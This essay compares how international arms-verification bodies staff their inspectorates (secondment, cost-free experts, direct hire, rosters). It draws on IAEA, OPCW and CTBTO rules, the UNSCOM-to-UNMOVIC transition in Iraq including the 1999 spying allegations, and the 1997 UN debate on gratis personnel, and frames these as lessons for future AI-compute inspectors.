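# Seconded or Directly Hired: Staffing International Verification Bodies, and What It Means for AI Inspectors

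## Who employs, pays and recalls an inspector

A verification body is an international organisation that checks whether states keep to an agreement, usually one about weapons. It needs nuclear engineers, chemists, seismologists and other specialists, many of whom already work for governments. It can get them in three main ways: a government lends them, a government pays for them while the body employs them, or the body hires them itself. The choice affects how much an inspector depends on a government and how much other governments trust the inspector's reports. Anyone designing an international inspectorate for AI training runs and data centres would face the same choice.

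### Three bodies and their technical staff

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, runs safeguards, which under its Statute are checks meant to keep nuclear material, equipment and facilities under its supervision out of military use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks what states declare about chemical weapons and about facilities that handle certain chemicals. *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, also mentions challenge inspections, which one state can request against another, and investigations of alleged use. The third body, a Preparatory Commission in Vienna generally known as the CTBTO, watches for nuclear explosions, all of which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids. The treaty's verification system consists of a network of detectors, a data centre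 and on-site inspections, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024). The treaty is not in force, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it needs had not ratified by November 2024. In the meantime, the Commission operates the detectors and prepares for inspections. *Navigating the CTBTO*, by Mayhew and Höfter, puts the network at more than 300 stations, plus laboratories, across 89 countries.

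Technical staff at these bodies do roughly four kinds of work. Field inspectors visit sites, take samples and compare what they find with what the state declared. Analysts interpret samples and sensor data, equipment specialists build and maintain the instruments, and planners decide where to look and write the procedures. The mix differs between bodies. The CTBTO has about 300 staff from more than 90 countries and recruits seismologists, radionuclide experts, data analysts and software developers, while the OPCW has a whole unit of inspectors. The kind of work affects staffing because a field inspector enters places that the host state would rather keep private, and a software developer in Vienna may never do so. A state might accept a rival state's employee as a software developer but object to the same person as a field inspector.

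### Four staffing models

Verification bodies' staffing arrangements differ in who selects an inspector, who pays them, who gives them instructions, who can end their assignment, and where they work next.

**Secondment** is an arrangement in which an employer, here usually a government, lends a person to another organisation and expects them back. The government that lends or pays for the expert is the sending government. Both sides usually take part in the selection. Under a United Nations instruction on gratis personnel (the UN's term for people whom governments or other bodies provide to it without charge), the requesting department evaluates the nominees and chooses the best qualified. The sending government pays for gratis personnel, but other seconded officials hold an ordinary contract with the organisation and draw its salary. The term "secondment" therefore indicates where someone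 is supposed to go afterwards, but little about who pays them now.

A **cost-free expert** is an expert who works at the IAEA at a member state's expense. The state may pay the salary itself, give the IAEA the money to pay it, or split the cost. *Cost-Free Experts* (2004) sets out the policy of the Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support, the US government panel that approves American support. The IAEA sends a request describing the job. If the panel approves it, a US project office looks for candidates, largely through the national laboratories, although sometimes the IAEA already has someone in mind. The expert becomes an IAEA employee with the same rights and responsibilities as regular staff. The first assignment typically lasts two years, and any extension needs the panel's approval, which becomes less likely each time. So although the IAEA is the employer, the state that funds the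 post has a large say in when the job ends.

The CTBTO uses the same label. Its *Voluntary Contributions Resources* lists cost-free experts and equipment as examples of "in-kind" contributions. According to its *Voluntary Contributions* (2025), Australia, France, South Korea and Russia provided such experts or junior officers that year.

**Direct hire** means that the verification body recruits, employs and pays the person from its own budget. Under the CTBTO's *Staff Regulations and Rules for the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2023), for example, the Executive Secretary, who heads the organisation, appoints staff below the senior grades directly and, so far as practicable, by competition. For senior posts, the Executive Secretary makes recommendations to the member states' commission. Employees' whole working time is at the Executive Secretary's disposal. The CTBTO is a non-career organisation,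 which means it offers only time-limited employment. Each appointment lasts at most three years, with no right to renewal, and employees are responsible for finding their next job.

A **roster** is a list of trained people, usually nominated by states, who keep their ordinary jobs until the body calls them up for a mission. The test-ban treaty's Protocol, as published by the CTBTO, sets one up for on-site inspections. States nominate people, and the head of the organisation can nominate its own staff. Every state then sees the names and has 30 days to refuse anyone on the list. A person it refuses may not inspect on its territory. This procedure for accepting or refusing named inspectors is called designation. For each inspection, the head of the organisation picks the team from the list.

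| | Secondment | Cost-free expert | Direct hire | Roster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Government nominates, body chooses | State seeks candidates, IAEA appoints | Body | States and body nominate, any state may refuse, body picks the team |
| Who pays? | Government or body | Member state, directly or through the IAEA | Body | Usually the ordinary employer |
| Who gives instructions? | Body | IAEA | Body | Body, during a mission |
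| Who can end it? | Government or body | IAEA, or the state by refusing an extension | Body | Body, or a state by objecting before an inspection |
| Where next? | Back to the sending government | Open | Open | Back to the ordinary job |

The answers vary a good deal except in the row on instructions, where the verification body is always in charge. This comes from a legal rule older than any of these organisations.

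### The rule against government instructions

Before the First World War, governments staffed the few international bureaux by temporarily lending them officials. The first plan for the League of Nations secretariat was similar, with nine national secretaries, each assisted by a staff from his own country. Hammarskjöld (1961) told this history in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, delivered at Oxford while he was UN Secretary-General and the Soviet Union was accusing him of bias in the Congo. He credited the League's first Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, with instead creating a staff drawn from many countries whose members, once appointed, served only the League. The League's regulations therefore prohibited officials from seeking or receiving instructions from any government.

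Article 100 of the United Nations Charter kept that wording almost unchanged and added a duty for member states. Staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. Member states undertake to respect the international character of the staff's responsibilities and not to seek to influence the staff. Hammarskjöld attributed the addition to the League's experience with Fascist Italy and Germany, whose pressure on their nationals had shown that a promise from the staff alone was too weak.

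Both duties reappear in the founding texts of the verification bodies. Article VII of the IAEA Statute extends the ban to instructions from "any source external to the Agency", and also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that established the OPCW, explicitly mentions inspectors and makes them responsible only to the organisation's two governing organs, the Conference of the States Parties and the Executive Council. New CTBTO staff swear to act "with the interests of the Commission only in view". The IAEA's *Oath of Office* for its Director General uses almost the same wording.

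The International Civil Service Commission's *Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service* (2023), a code for staff across the UN system, states that international civil servants do not represent governments, and applies this equally to people on secondment. On paper, then, an engineer on a two-year loan from a ministry owes the same undivided loyalty as a colleague who was hired directly.

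The duty on staff is easier to enforce than the duty on governments. The head of an organisation can discipline or dismiss an employee who takes orders from a government, but none of the three articles sets a penalty for a government that gives such orders.

### The salary and the job at home

While an engineer from a national nuclear laboratory spends two years at a verification body, the laboratory, or the ministry above it, may still decide on her pension, her promotion and the post she returns to. If she comes across a finding that would embarrass her government or an ally, she can work out how her superiors would like the report to read without being told. If she then softens a sentence, she has not broken the rule against seeking or receiving instructions, even though she had a career incentive to do it. Her government has not clearly broken its own promise either, since it only kept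 running an ordinary personnel system.

Staff rules rarely rely on the oath of loyalty alone, apparently because their drafters doubt it is enough. The CTBTO's rules forbid the Executive Secretary to approve any payment from a government to a staff member, but allow approval of money from private sources in exceptional cases. The American policy on cost-free experts bars them from serving as safeguards inspectors or managers, although they may join an inspection as technical experts. The UN instruction also bars gratis personnel from supervising staff.

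A government's consent to an inspector's appointment can matter as much as its money. In 1945, during the preparations for the UN, one delegation proposed that appointments to the secretariat require the consent of the candidate's own government. It argued that the secretariat needed governments' confidence and that officials would be fully international once appointed. Hammarskjöld recalled that most states rejected the idea because it would indirectly let in political pressure. Secondment can reintroduce a similar consent requirement through the contract.

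Vladimir Yakimetz was a Soviet translator and later programme officer at the UN. According to the United Nations summary of his case, he served a five-year appointment from 1977 and then received a one-year extension, with a letter stating that he was "on secondment" from the Soviet government. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States, and the UN let his contract lapse that December. The dispute that followed was partly about whether his secondment barred him from further UN employment. The UN's Administrative Tribunal ruled against him, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found that the Tribunal had not erred in its reading of the Charter. Yakimetz was not an inspector, and his break with his government was nearly total. But other seconded officials could see from his case that if they fell out with the government that sent them, they might lose the international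 job as well as the one at home.

Direct hire solves only part of the problem. A directly hired inspector's government does not pay her salary and cannot recall her. But on a three-year contract she too will soon be looking for work, and sooner still if the contract is shorter. In a field like nuclear engineering, the likely employers include her own government and the companies it licenses. Her government may also have influence over her because she has family at home and a passport to renew.

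### Four yardsticks

**Loyalty** is about whose interests an inspector serves while doing the job. An observable sign of disloyalty is information or direction passing between an inspector and a government outside official channels. CTBTO staff, for example, may not give a government unpublished information they learned through their work except in the course of their duties or with authorisation, and this obligation continues after they leave. Successful disloyalty stays hidden, so a clean record is weak evidence of loyalty.

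**Impartiality** means that the findings are even-handed and that states believe they are. Maintaining that belief is part of the job. A version of the International Civil Service Commission's *Standards of conduct* includes in independence a duty to consider how one's conduct may be perceived. A state shows that it doubts an inspector's impartiality when it refuses a named inspector, or disputes a result, because of who the inspector is. Refusals are a rough measure, since the test-ban Protocol does not require a state to give its reasons.

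Loyalty and impartiality are easily confused, but an inspector can have one without the other. An inspector who secretly copies her reports to her home ministry is disloyal even if every measurement in them is accurate. An inspector who serves the organisation faithfully may still be prejudiced against the country he is inspecting, or may be unprejudiced but disbelieved because of his nationality. The Protocol addresses this last problem with a blunt rule that bars nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state from the team, however loyal they are. Hammarskjöld had a more demanding standard. Responding to a remark attributed to the Soviet leader Khrushchev that there are no neutral men, he more or less agreed, but maintained that a person of integrity could still carry out "neutral actions". On that view, inspectors should be judged by their work, and their private sympathies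 matter only if they affect it.

**Skills currency** is how closely an expert's knowledge matches current practice in the field. A reasonable sign of it is how recently the person did hands-on work of the kind they now inspect. Skills currency is also one of the main reasons for borrowing experts. The Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support preferred to fund experts for short specialised projects and for subjects in which the IAEA had not yet developed its own expertise.

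**Knowledge loss** is what an organisation can no longer do or remember after someone leaves. It shows in the time between an expert's departure and the day a successor can do the same work unaided. Small staffs make it worse, and these staffs are small by design. The IAEA Statute calls for a minimum of permanent staff, and the Chemical Weapons Convention for no more people than the work requires. A single specialist may therefore be the only one who understands a particular instrument or a particular country's file. Arrangements that keep skills current through frequent turnover will often lose more knowledge, unless the people who leave have had time to teach those who stay.

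## Iraq, 1991 to 2007: from lent inspectors to UN employees

Iraq allows an unusually direct comparison of staffing models because the UN set up two successive inspection bodies there and staffed them differently. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres. The IAEA took on the nuclear work. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest, and governments lent it almost all of its professional staff. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and never went back. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which employed its staff directly.

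### An inspectorate without a budget

According to Buchanan (2001), in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview*, UNSCOM was expected to finish within six months, once Iraq had handed over its weapons. Perhaps for that reason, the Security Council gave it sweeping powers but no budget. In October 1991 its head, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, told the Council that he still had no approved budget and could offer only short-term posts. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, part of a history compiled by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, attributes the staffing model directly to this lack of funding, which forced UNSCOM to use the people and equipment that member states would provide for free.

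Ewen Buchanan was one of these people. In 1995 UNSCOM asked the British Foreign Office to find a replacement for a departing official. Buchanan had already left the Foreign Office, but it offered him the job and paid his salary while he was at UNSCOM. Inspectors came on similar terms. A British soldier on a mission to Iraq stayed on the army's payroll, and the UN paid about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs. Only support staff, such as accountants, travel clerks and secretaries, received UN salaries.

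Even the money for support staff did not come from member states' regular dues. Under a 1992 resolution, governments transferred frozen Iraqi assets to the UN. The United States put in about $200 million, of which UNSCOM received roughly $60 million. When that ran out after three or four years, UNSCOM relied mainly on cash from the Gulf states. France provided protective suits and gas masks, Britain computers, and Germany helicopters. Ekeus often complained that he had taken the job to run an organisation but was spending much of his time raising money for it.

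UNSCOM got its first steady income in 1996. Iraq began to export oil under UN supervision that year, and UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds. According to Buchanan, the share was based on UNSCOM's cash spending of about $16 million every six months, which was 0.8 per cent of the roughly $2 billion of exports the original deal allowed in that time. That spending excluded most professional salaries, which governments paid, so the UN had in effect set UNSCOM's income on the assumption that it would keep borrowing its experts.

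As the Council adjusted the limit on oil sales, UNSCOM began to take in much more than it spent. It used some of the money to pay for things it had previously borrowed, such as aircraft, but it still relied mainly on lent professionals when it closed. A lack of money therefore explains fairly well why UNSCOM borrowed staff in 1991, but not why it was still doing so in 1998. By then, habit and convenience were probably more important reasons.

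### What lending bought

The first UNSCOM team was in Iraq within two months of the organisation's creation. Buchanan recalled that UNSCOM could ignore the UN's normal recruitment and purchasing procedures, under which a photocopier took six months to arrive. If it needed an interpreter of aerial photographs, it asked a government to send one for half a year.

It also got people the UN could hardly have found through a job advertisement. Drawing on his own time as an UNSCOM inspector, Tucker (1996) wrote in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that hundreds of weapons experts had served on UNSCOM and IAEA teams in the first five years, for two weeks or more at a time. Many came from national defence laboratories. Very few people have ever produced chemical or biological agents in bulk or loaded them into weapons, and those who have come from a handful of states.

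A case Tucker described shows why this sort of experience was useful. At Al Hakam, a factory in the desert south-west of Baghdad, Iraq claimed to be making animal feed and a bacterial pesticide for crops. Inspectors noticed that the spray dryer on the pesticide line could make particles too fine to settle on plants but the right size to float in the air and lodge deep in a person's lungs. An inspector who had never worked with such equipment might well have missed this. Documents later confirmed that Iraq had meant the plant to produce biological weapons, and UNSCOM blew it up in 1996.

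A few governments also gave UNSCOM intelligence, showing it satellite photographs and passing on what defectors had told them. UNSCOM could use the photographs to brief the chairman's office and chief inspectors, but its analysts could not keep copies. The United States therefore lent it a U-2 surveillance plane. UNSCOM chose the places to photograph and received the developed film for its own analysis. According to Tucker, governments were nervous at first about exposing their sources, but several became willing to share intelligence because inspections were the only way to get rid of Iraq's remaining weapons. That motive has little to do with who employed the inspectors, so UNSCOM might have received much of this help even if it had hired them directly.

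The short loans also had drawbacks. UNMOVIC found that countries had often sent their best experts in the early years and less experienced ones later. An inspector who knew a factory was often unavailable for the return visit, and the replacement spent much of the mission learning about the site, the unresolved issues and the Iraqi officials involved. A small core of people who kept coming back provided some continuity. By the criteria above, UNSCOM did well at keeping skills current, at least at first, but badly at retaining knowledge.

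Lending also shaped who was on the teams. The main suppliers in Tucker's list were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, New Zealand, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Buchanan conceded a bias towards "western Anglo-Saxon teams", but pointed out that UNSCOM had asked many other governments. They replied that they had no suitable people, could not spare them or could not afford to send them. China offered experts only after the Australian diplomat Richard Butler succeeded Ekeus in 1997. If the sending government has to pay, an inspectorate will tend to draw its people from rich and interested countries, even if nobody intends it.

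UNSCOM told all inspectors to take no instructions from their governments. Tucker thought national interests and perspectives still influenced many of them, if only unconsciously. He also saw teams of different nationalities quickly develop a strong loyalty to the UN mission.

### The spying allegations

Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying since 1991. It claimed that a few states controlled the inspectors, and that the inspectors were more interested in collecting intelligence, perhaps for hostile purposes, than in disarmament. For a time it barred American inspectors from the country. Iraq's word alone was poor evidence, because it was hiding weapons programmes and had reason to discredit the people looking for them. But in early 1999 American newspapers published detailed reports that supported some of its claims.

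The Clinton administration admitted some of this. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, it confirmed that it had provided photo reconnaissance and installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraqi security services. It said that UNSCOM had asked for this help and that UN resolutions explicitly called for it. The *Washington Post* then reported that the United States had given UNSCOM's leaders only the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Administration officials said they had obtained the extra material while helping UNSCOM, and they blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard its weapons and its regime.

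Ekeus accepted more generally, in interviews for the same oral history project, that some of what inspectors learned might get back to their governments. Buchanan considered this "impossible to police".

On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe*, citing unnamed people in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's investigation of Iraqi concealment to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services. The information had reportedly helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

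The most serious report appeared in the *Washington Post* on 2 March. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises it as saying that in 1996 UNSCOM needed equipment to send pictures from its cameras in Iraqi installations to its Baghdad headquarters. American technicians installed and operated this equipment, and allegedly hid antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. This time UNSCOM supposedly did not know, and the information had nothing to do with its mandate. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing of any such operation.

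Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, separately alleged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. He had been an insider, but he was accusing others rather than confessing. In 2001 Buchanan still did not know how much of all this was true, though he noticed that nobody in Washington had called it nonsense. He also thought the affair was unfair to the thousands of people who had done hard and sometimes dangerous work in Iraq.

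If the March report was accurate, hiring inspectors directly would not have prevented the worst abuse, because the antennas were in equipment on UNSCOM's premises that a government's technicians had installed and ran. Lending inspectors matters more for the kind of leak that Ekeus had in mind. A chemist who goes back to a defence laboratory after two weeks in Iraq will talk to colleagues there, some of whom may write intelligence assessments. A UN contract makes such leaks less likely by putting more time and distance between the inspector and the laboratory, although a UN employee can pass on secrets too.

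### The effect on access and reputation

UNSCOM lost access before the spying reports appeared, so the reports did not cause the loss. Iraq stopped disarmament inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. The UN withdrew its staff in mid-December, just before American and British air strikes. Buchanan thought Iraq had given up on cooperation because the Council had not rewarded it for acknowledged progress on nuclear issues. Iraq's older suspicions may have contributed, but it is hard to know how seriously Iraqi leaders took their own accusations.

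The reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Arms Control Today judged at the time that they might have fatally undermined its credibility. Butler, who was already under attack in the Council, announced on 4 February that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. But the allegations were only one cause of UNSCOM's difficulties. Some Council members had begun to discuss a new arrangement within days of the December bombing, weeks before the first newspaper reports. Buchanan believed that France was the first to do so.

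Years later, UNMOVIC described a "strong perception" that UNSCOM had been under the influence of the United States and, to a lesser degree, Britain, and attributed it to the close cooperation and assistance that some states had provided. By then, what any individual inspector had done hardly mattered, because an inspection body also has to be seen as impartial, and several governments whose support UNSCOM needed no longer saw it that way.

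### The review panel and resolution 1284

On 30 January 1999 the Security Council set up a panel to work out how inspections could resume. Of its 20 members, 14 came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so it was unlikely to be hostile to the inspectors. Its chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Amorim, reported in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999) that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. Large gaps remained in what UNSCOM knew about biological weapons, but it had eliminated most of Iraq's banned programmes.

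The panel thought well of UNSCOM's technical work but advised the UN to limit its use of cost-free personnel and to employ more people directly "wherever operationally possible". Anyone with an appointment of a year or more would be an international civil servant. A roster of specialists could supplement the permanent staff, and the organisation should have its own scientific analysis and a long-term, independent source of money. The relationship with intelligence providers should be "one-way only", so governments could give information to the inspectors but would get none in return.

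The panel cited UN policy for its advice on cost-free staff, because the General Assembly had recently restricted the use of free personnel throughout the organisation. Springer thought the spying reports also influenced the advice. The panel did not weigh the advantages of lent experts against their disadvantages, and Amorim noted that it had not considered the staffing implications of a "renovated UNSCOM" at length. Its recommendation is therefore better evidence of what experienced insiders considered politically necessary than of which model produces better inspections.

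The Council created UNMOVIC on 17 December 1999 through resolution 1284, with eleven members in favour and Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstaining. The text, as given in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, calls for qualified and experienced staff "drawn from the broadest possible geographical base". They would be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars them from taking instructions from governments. The resolution also calls for technical and cultural training, and makes Iraq liable for the full costs of UNMOVIC's work.

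The resolution neither specifies who should pay the staff nor forbids secondment, so UNMOVIC could arguably have continued to borrow people, provided they counted as international civil servants while they served. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat and former IAEA head who first led UNMOVIC, decided in his organisational plan to put them on the UN payroll. He could do this because, unlike Ekeus in 1991, he already had a share of Iraq's oil revenue to draw on.

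### How Blix staffed UNMOVIC

Under Blix's plan, which the UN published in April (United Nations, 2000), the UN would pay UNMOVIC's staff and employ them under its own conditions. Cost-free experts could join only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. UNSCOM's remaining professionals had no right to transfer, but they could compete with other applicants for the new posts.

UNMOVIC gave its headquarters staff in New York fixed-term contracts. To supplement them, it trained a roster of specialists from more than 50 countries. When it called these specialists up to serve in Iraq, it paid them under short-term UN contracts instead of leaving their pay to their usual employers. This was a compromise between borrowing and hiring, because many of them presumably had jobs at home to return to. Governments lent only a few specialists, for example in medicine and communications.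 By early 2003 UNMOVIC had more than 100 inspectors in Iraq, along with 58 support staff.

Training changed just as much. UNSCOM had given chief inspectors three days of training in Bahrain before a mission, and other inspectors had learned on the job. UNMOVIC required several weeks for everyone, both headquarters staff and people on the roster. The courses covered banned weapons, civilian technology with military uses, sampling, safety and Iraqi culture. They also let future teammates work together before they had to do so in front of Iraqi officials. UNMOVIC appointed chief inspectors only from its headquarters staff, whereas UNSCOM had often used outsiders.

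Blix adopted the panel's one-way rule for intelligence. Only he and a single office were to receive it, and the official in charge of that office could share sensitive material only with Blix and people he had named. Under the United Nations plan, staff could still talk to the providers to clarify a point or say what kind of information would be useful, but they could not report back on what they had found at a site.

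### Did UNMOVIC lose expertise?

A Washington Institute report on a policy forum claimed at the time that some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by preventing the appointment of dedicated and experienced arms control professionals, and that Blix was resisting this. It also complained that the Council would now supervise UNMOVIC's chairman much more closely than it had supervised UNSCOM's.

UNMOVIC started with much less experience than UNSCOM had built up, but most of the loss seems to have happened during the long break in inspections, before the new employment terms could have driven anyone away. By April 2000, when Blix presented his plan, inspections had been at a standstill for 16 months and about two thirds of UNSCOM's professionals had already left. UNMOVIC later estimated that it had kept "perhaps around one third" of its predecessor's experienced staff, though the two figures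 may not count exactly the same people. UNSCOM might have kept more of its staff through the break if it had been able to offer permanent contracts.

Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, an average of more than six inspections a day. Inspectors had never visited 88 of the sites before. A directly employed staff with a roster could therefore mount a large operation at short notice, once it had had time to prepare.

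Quality is harder to judge. UNMOVIC's inspectors had found no stockpiles of banned weapons when they left, just before the American-led invasion. Nobody found any after the invasion either, but incompetent inspectors would also have found none. A better test would have been another plant like Al Hakam, whose real purpose only an expert could recognise, but there may not have been one left to find. UNMOVIC thought that more time would have made its inspections more thorough and its conclusions more trustworthy.

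UNMOVIC also admitted, in its own account, to a shortage of experienced people. Blix had planned to rotate staff between field operations and analysis, but the two divisions competed for the same few experts because inspections and reports to the Council were due at the same time. UNMOVIC thought that the roster members might have eased this as they gained experience. Fermentation experts, munitions specialists, missile engineers and interpreters who understood technical Arabic were hard to find under both systems. Direct hire apparently did not make that problem much worse. The roster helped UNMOVIC look for particular skills, but it could not increase the number of weapons specialists, because only a few weapons programmes had ever trained them.

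Most of this evidence comes from UNMOVIC, which had an interest in showing that it had improved on its predecessor, UNSCOM. The evidence is more credible where it reflects badly on UNMOVIC or well on UNSCOM, as in the passages on the staff shortage and on the excellent experts governments lent in the early years.

### Did it lose intelligence?

The sharper dispute was about the one-way rule. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, called it shortsighted to stop inspectors from sharing information with governments. Suppose a government passes on a defector's tip about a factory. If the inspectors go there and report back, the government learns whether the defector is reliable, corrects its assessment and can provide a better tip next time. It also sees that the inspectors are using its secrets properly, which may encourage it to share more.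 If the case involves smuggled equipment, it can prosecute the exporter. ISIS argued that such exchanges had been critical to many of the best inspections of the 1990s. It distinguished them from spying, in which a state uses inspectors for missions outside their mandate, and it supported Blix's other efforts to keep his staff independent.

The same information can serve both purposes. A description of a guarded compound may help a government assess a defector, and it may also help its air force. After the December 1998 strikes, this was a practical concern. A controlled procedure like the one ISIS wanted might have limited the information that went back to governments, but Iraq and its supporters on the Council would have had to trust the people operating it.

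UNMOVIC conceded part of the criticism, acknowledging that providers naturally expect feedback and that its policy "may have discouraged some information" from reaching it. It could not say how much, and probably nobody outside the intelligence services could. Governments still gave UNMOVIC leads about underground facilities and mobile laboratories in the winter of 2002 to 2003, and it could also use American U-2 and French Mirage aircraft. The story of the mobile biological laboratories later proved false. This supports ISIS's argument, because a government with an unreliable source especially needs to hear about failed searches, although it could learn some of this from Blix's public reports to the Council.

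Lent staff could also discourage sharing. States and companies will not hand over secrets unless they trust the recipient to protect them, and UNSCOM had found it harder to show that it would because so many of its staff came from other governments. A country might give a document to the UN but hesitate if an employee of a rival's defence ministry would be reading it. UNMOVIC may therefore have gained some information through its employment terms and lost some through the one-way rule. An inspectorate does not have to adopt both policies, since it can employ its own staff and still send controlled feedback to governments.

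### What else changed

UNMOVIC differed from UNSCOM in much more than its contracts.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | Weeks | More than two years |
| Money | Donations and frozen assets, oil revenue from 1996 | Oil revenue from the start |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors | Several weeks for everyone |
| Analysis | By the same staff who ran inspections | By a separate division |
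| Equipment | Mostly from governments | Mostly its own |
| Satellite images | Almost all from governments | Bought commercially, with some from governments |
| Iraq's banned weapons | Large stocks at the start | Mostly destroyed already |

In 1991 UNSCOM had to rely on governments for satellite images. By 2003 UNMOVIC could buy commercial pictures that showed details 60 centimetres across, so it would have been less dependent on Washington than UNSCOM was even if governments had lent it all its inspectors.

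The threat of war also gave Iraq a reason to admit UNMOVIC's inspectors, regardless of who paid them. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* noted that President Bush's speech to the UN in September 2002 and Congress's authorisation of force in October had added urgency to the inspections. American and other forces were gathering in the Gulf when UNMOVIC started work. Its access to 411 sites is therefore poor evidence that Iraq trusted UN employees more than lent inspectors.

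The employment terms more plausibly explain two other improvements, continuity and UNMOVIC's reputation for independence. Headquarters staff on fixed-term contracts could keep track of a site's history, while visitors on two-week loans could not. On independence, UNMOVIC reported that its broad mix of nationalities had made it impossible for Iraq to accuse all its teams of hidden agendas. That explanation credits the inspectors' nationalities rather than their employment terms, and the UN had changed both at the same time. But the two are connected in practice, because a body that pays its own inspectors can recruit from countries that could never afford to lend them.

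UNMOVIC's inspectors spent less than four months in Iraq, and the Council closed the organisation in June 2007 without sending them back. It never faced years of confrontation like those that wore down UNSCOM's reputation. Blix also had more than two years to recruit and train his staff before the first inspection, whereas UNSCOM had to put weapons specialists into a hostile country within weeks of its creation in 1991.

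## The UN's limits on personnel provided free by governments

In March 1999 the Amorim panel cited a policy on free staff that the General Assembly had adopted 18 months earlier. The policy allowed the Secretariat, the UN's central staff, to accept most kinds of gratis personnel in only two situations. It predated the newspaper reports about spying in Iraq by more than a year, and grew out of an argument about money and about which countries' nationals were filling the UN's offices.

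### How the Secretariat came to depend on lent staff

The UN had long accepted some free staff without much controversy, such as interns, junior "associate experts" and specialists for technical aid projects. The Secretariat called them type I. Type II was everyone else provided free by a government or other body, and their number grew quickly in the 1990s. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 49th meeting* (1997), the UN's Controller, Jean-Pierre Halbwachs, said this happened because new peacekeeping operations and war crimes tribunals needed people at once, and member states did not always provide enough money for the work they had approved. The Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible* reports that a UN spokesman, Fred Eckhard, later recalled that the UN had lacked the staff to manage 80,000 troops in 18 places.

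In November 1996 the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, reported to the General Assembly on staff lent free by governments. A summary by the United Nations (1997) gives his figures for the end of October. The peacekeeping department had 141 lent military officers, 124 of them at headquarters. UNSCOM had 112 lent staff, the humanitarian department had 66, and the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had a combined 87. The total, including smaller groups elsewhere, was a little over 440. Lent staff had also begun to work in economic research, internal oversight and administration. Boutros-Ghali acknowledged that the UN could no longer carry out some of its activities without them.

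About 80 per cent of gratis personnel came from developed countries. A 1997 United Nations update, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities*, lists the nationalities of the 134 gratis personnel at peacekeeping headquarters in March of that year. The United States had lent 13, France and Italy ten each, and Canada nine. Among developing countries, Argentina and Brazil had lent the most, with 15 between them. At the Rwanda tribunal, 15 of the 34 lent staff were Dutch, and the Netherlands was also paying for six Canadians.

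Most personnel provided free by governments remained employees of those governments, so Article 100 of the Charter did not formally apply to them. Many had signed agreements with similar obligations, but some had no agreement with the UN at all. The Secretariat mostly accepted whomever a government nominated, without checking the person's background or qualifications.

### Who should pay for the UN's work

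The Fifth Committee, in which all member states discuss the UN's budget and administration, debated the report in March 1997. Almost everyone agreed that the UN was short of money, but they disagreed about what should happen when member states approved a task without funding it.

Conrad Mselle chaired the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a smaller body that examines UN budgets for the Assembly. He wanted every budget to show all the positions a task required, including those currently filled by gratis personnel. If the money fell short, he said, the Secretary-General should go back to the Assembly, which could either provide more or reduce the task. He argued that using gratis personnel to fill the gap would in the long run distort "the equality of Member States". Daudi Mwakawago of Tanzania, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc that then had 132 developing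 countries, complained that some of the countries pressing hardest for cuts to the UN's resources saw little wrong with gratis personnel.

Free staff also cost the UN money. Governments were paying the 124 officers at peacekeeping headquarters about $12.5 million a year. For each officer, the UN spent about $17,900 a year on office space, secretarial help and other support, plus $12,800 in initial costs such as furniture and computers. With travel, the UN's costs came to about a third of the officers' salaries. The UN tried to recover some of this with a 13 per cent charge, but several governments refused to pay it, arguing that the UN was already saving money and gaining expertise. Japan, itself a rich country, thought it unfair for all members to share these indirect costs, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 51st meeting* (1997).

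Paul Menkveld of the Netherlands, speaking for the European Union, gave the main defence of the practice. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 50th meeting* (1997), he went through the 442 lent staff department by department and argued that special circumstances explained nearly all of them. He said the Assembly itself had encouraged the Secretary-General to seek officers provided free by governments for peacekeeping. He also said that slow recruitment had held up both tribunals, and that their prosecutors could not have achieved what they had without lent investigators and lawyers. He wanted clearer rules but thought the Secretary-General's proposed limits were too restrictive.

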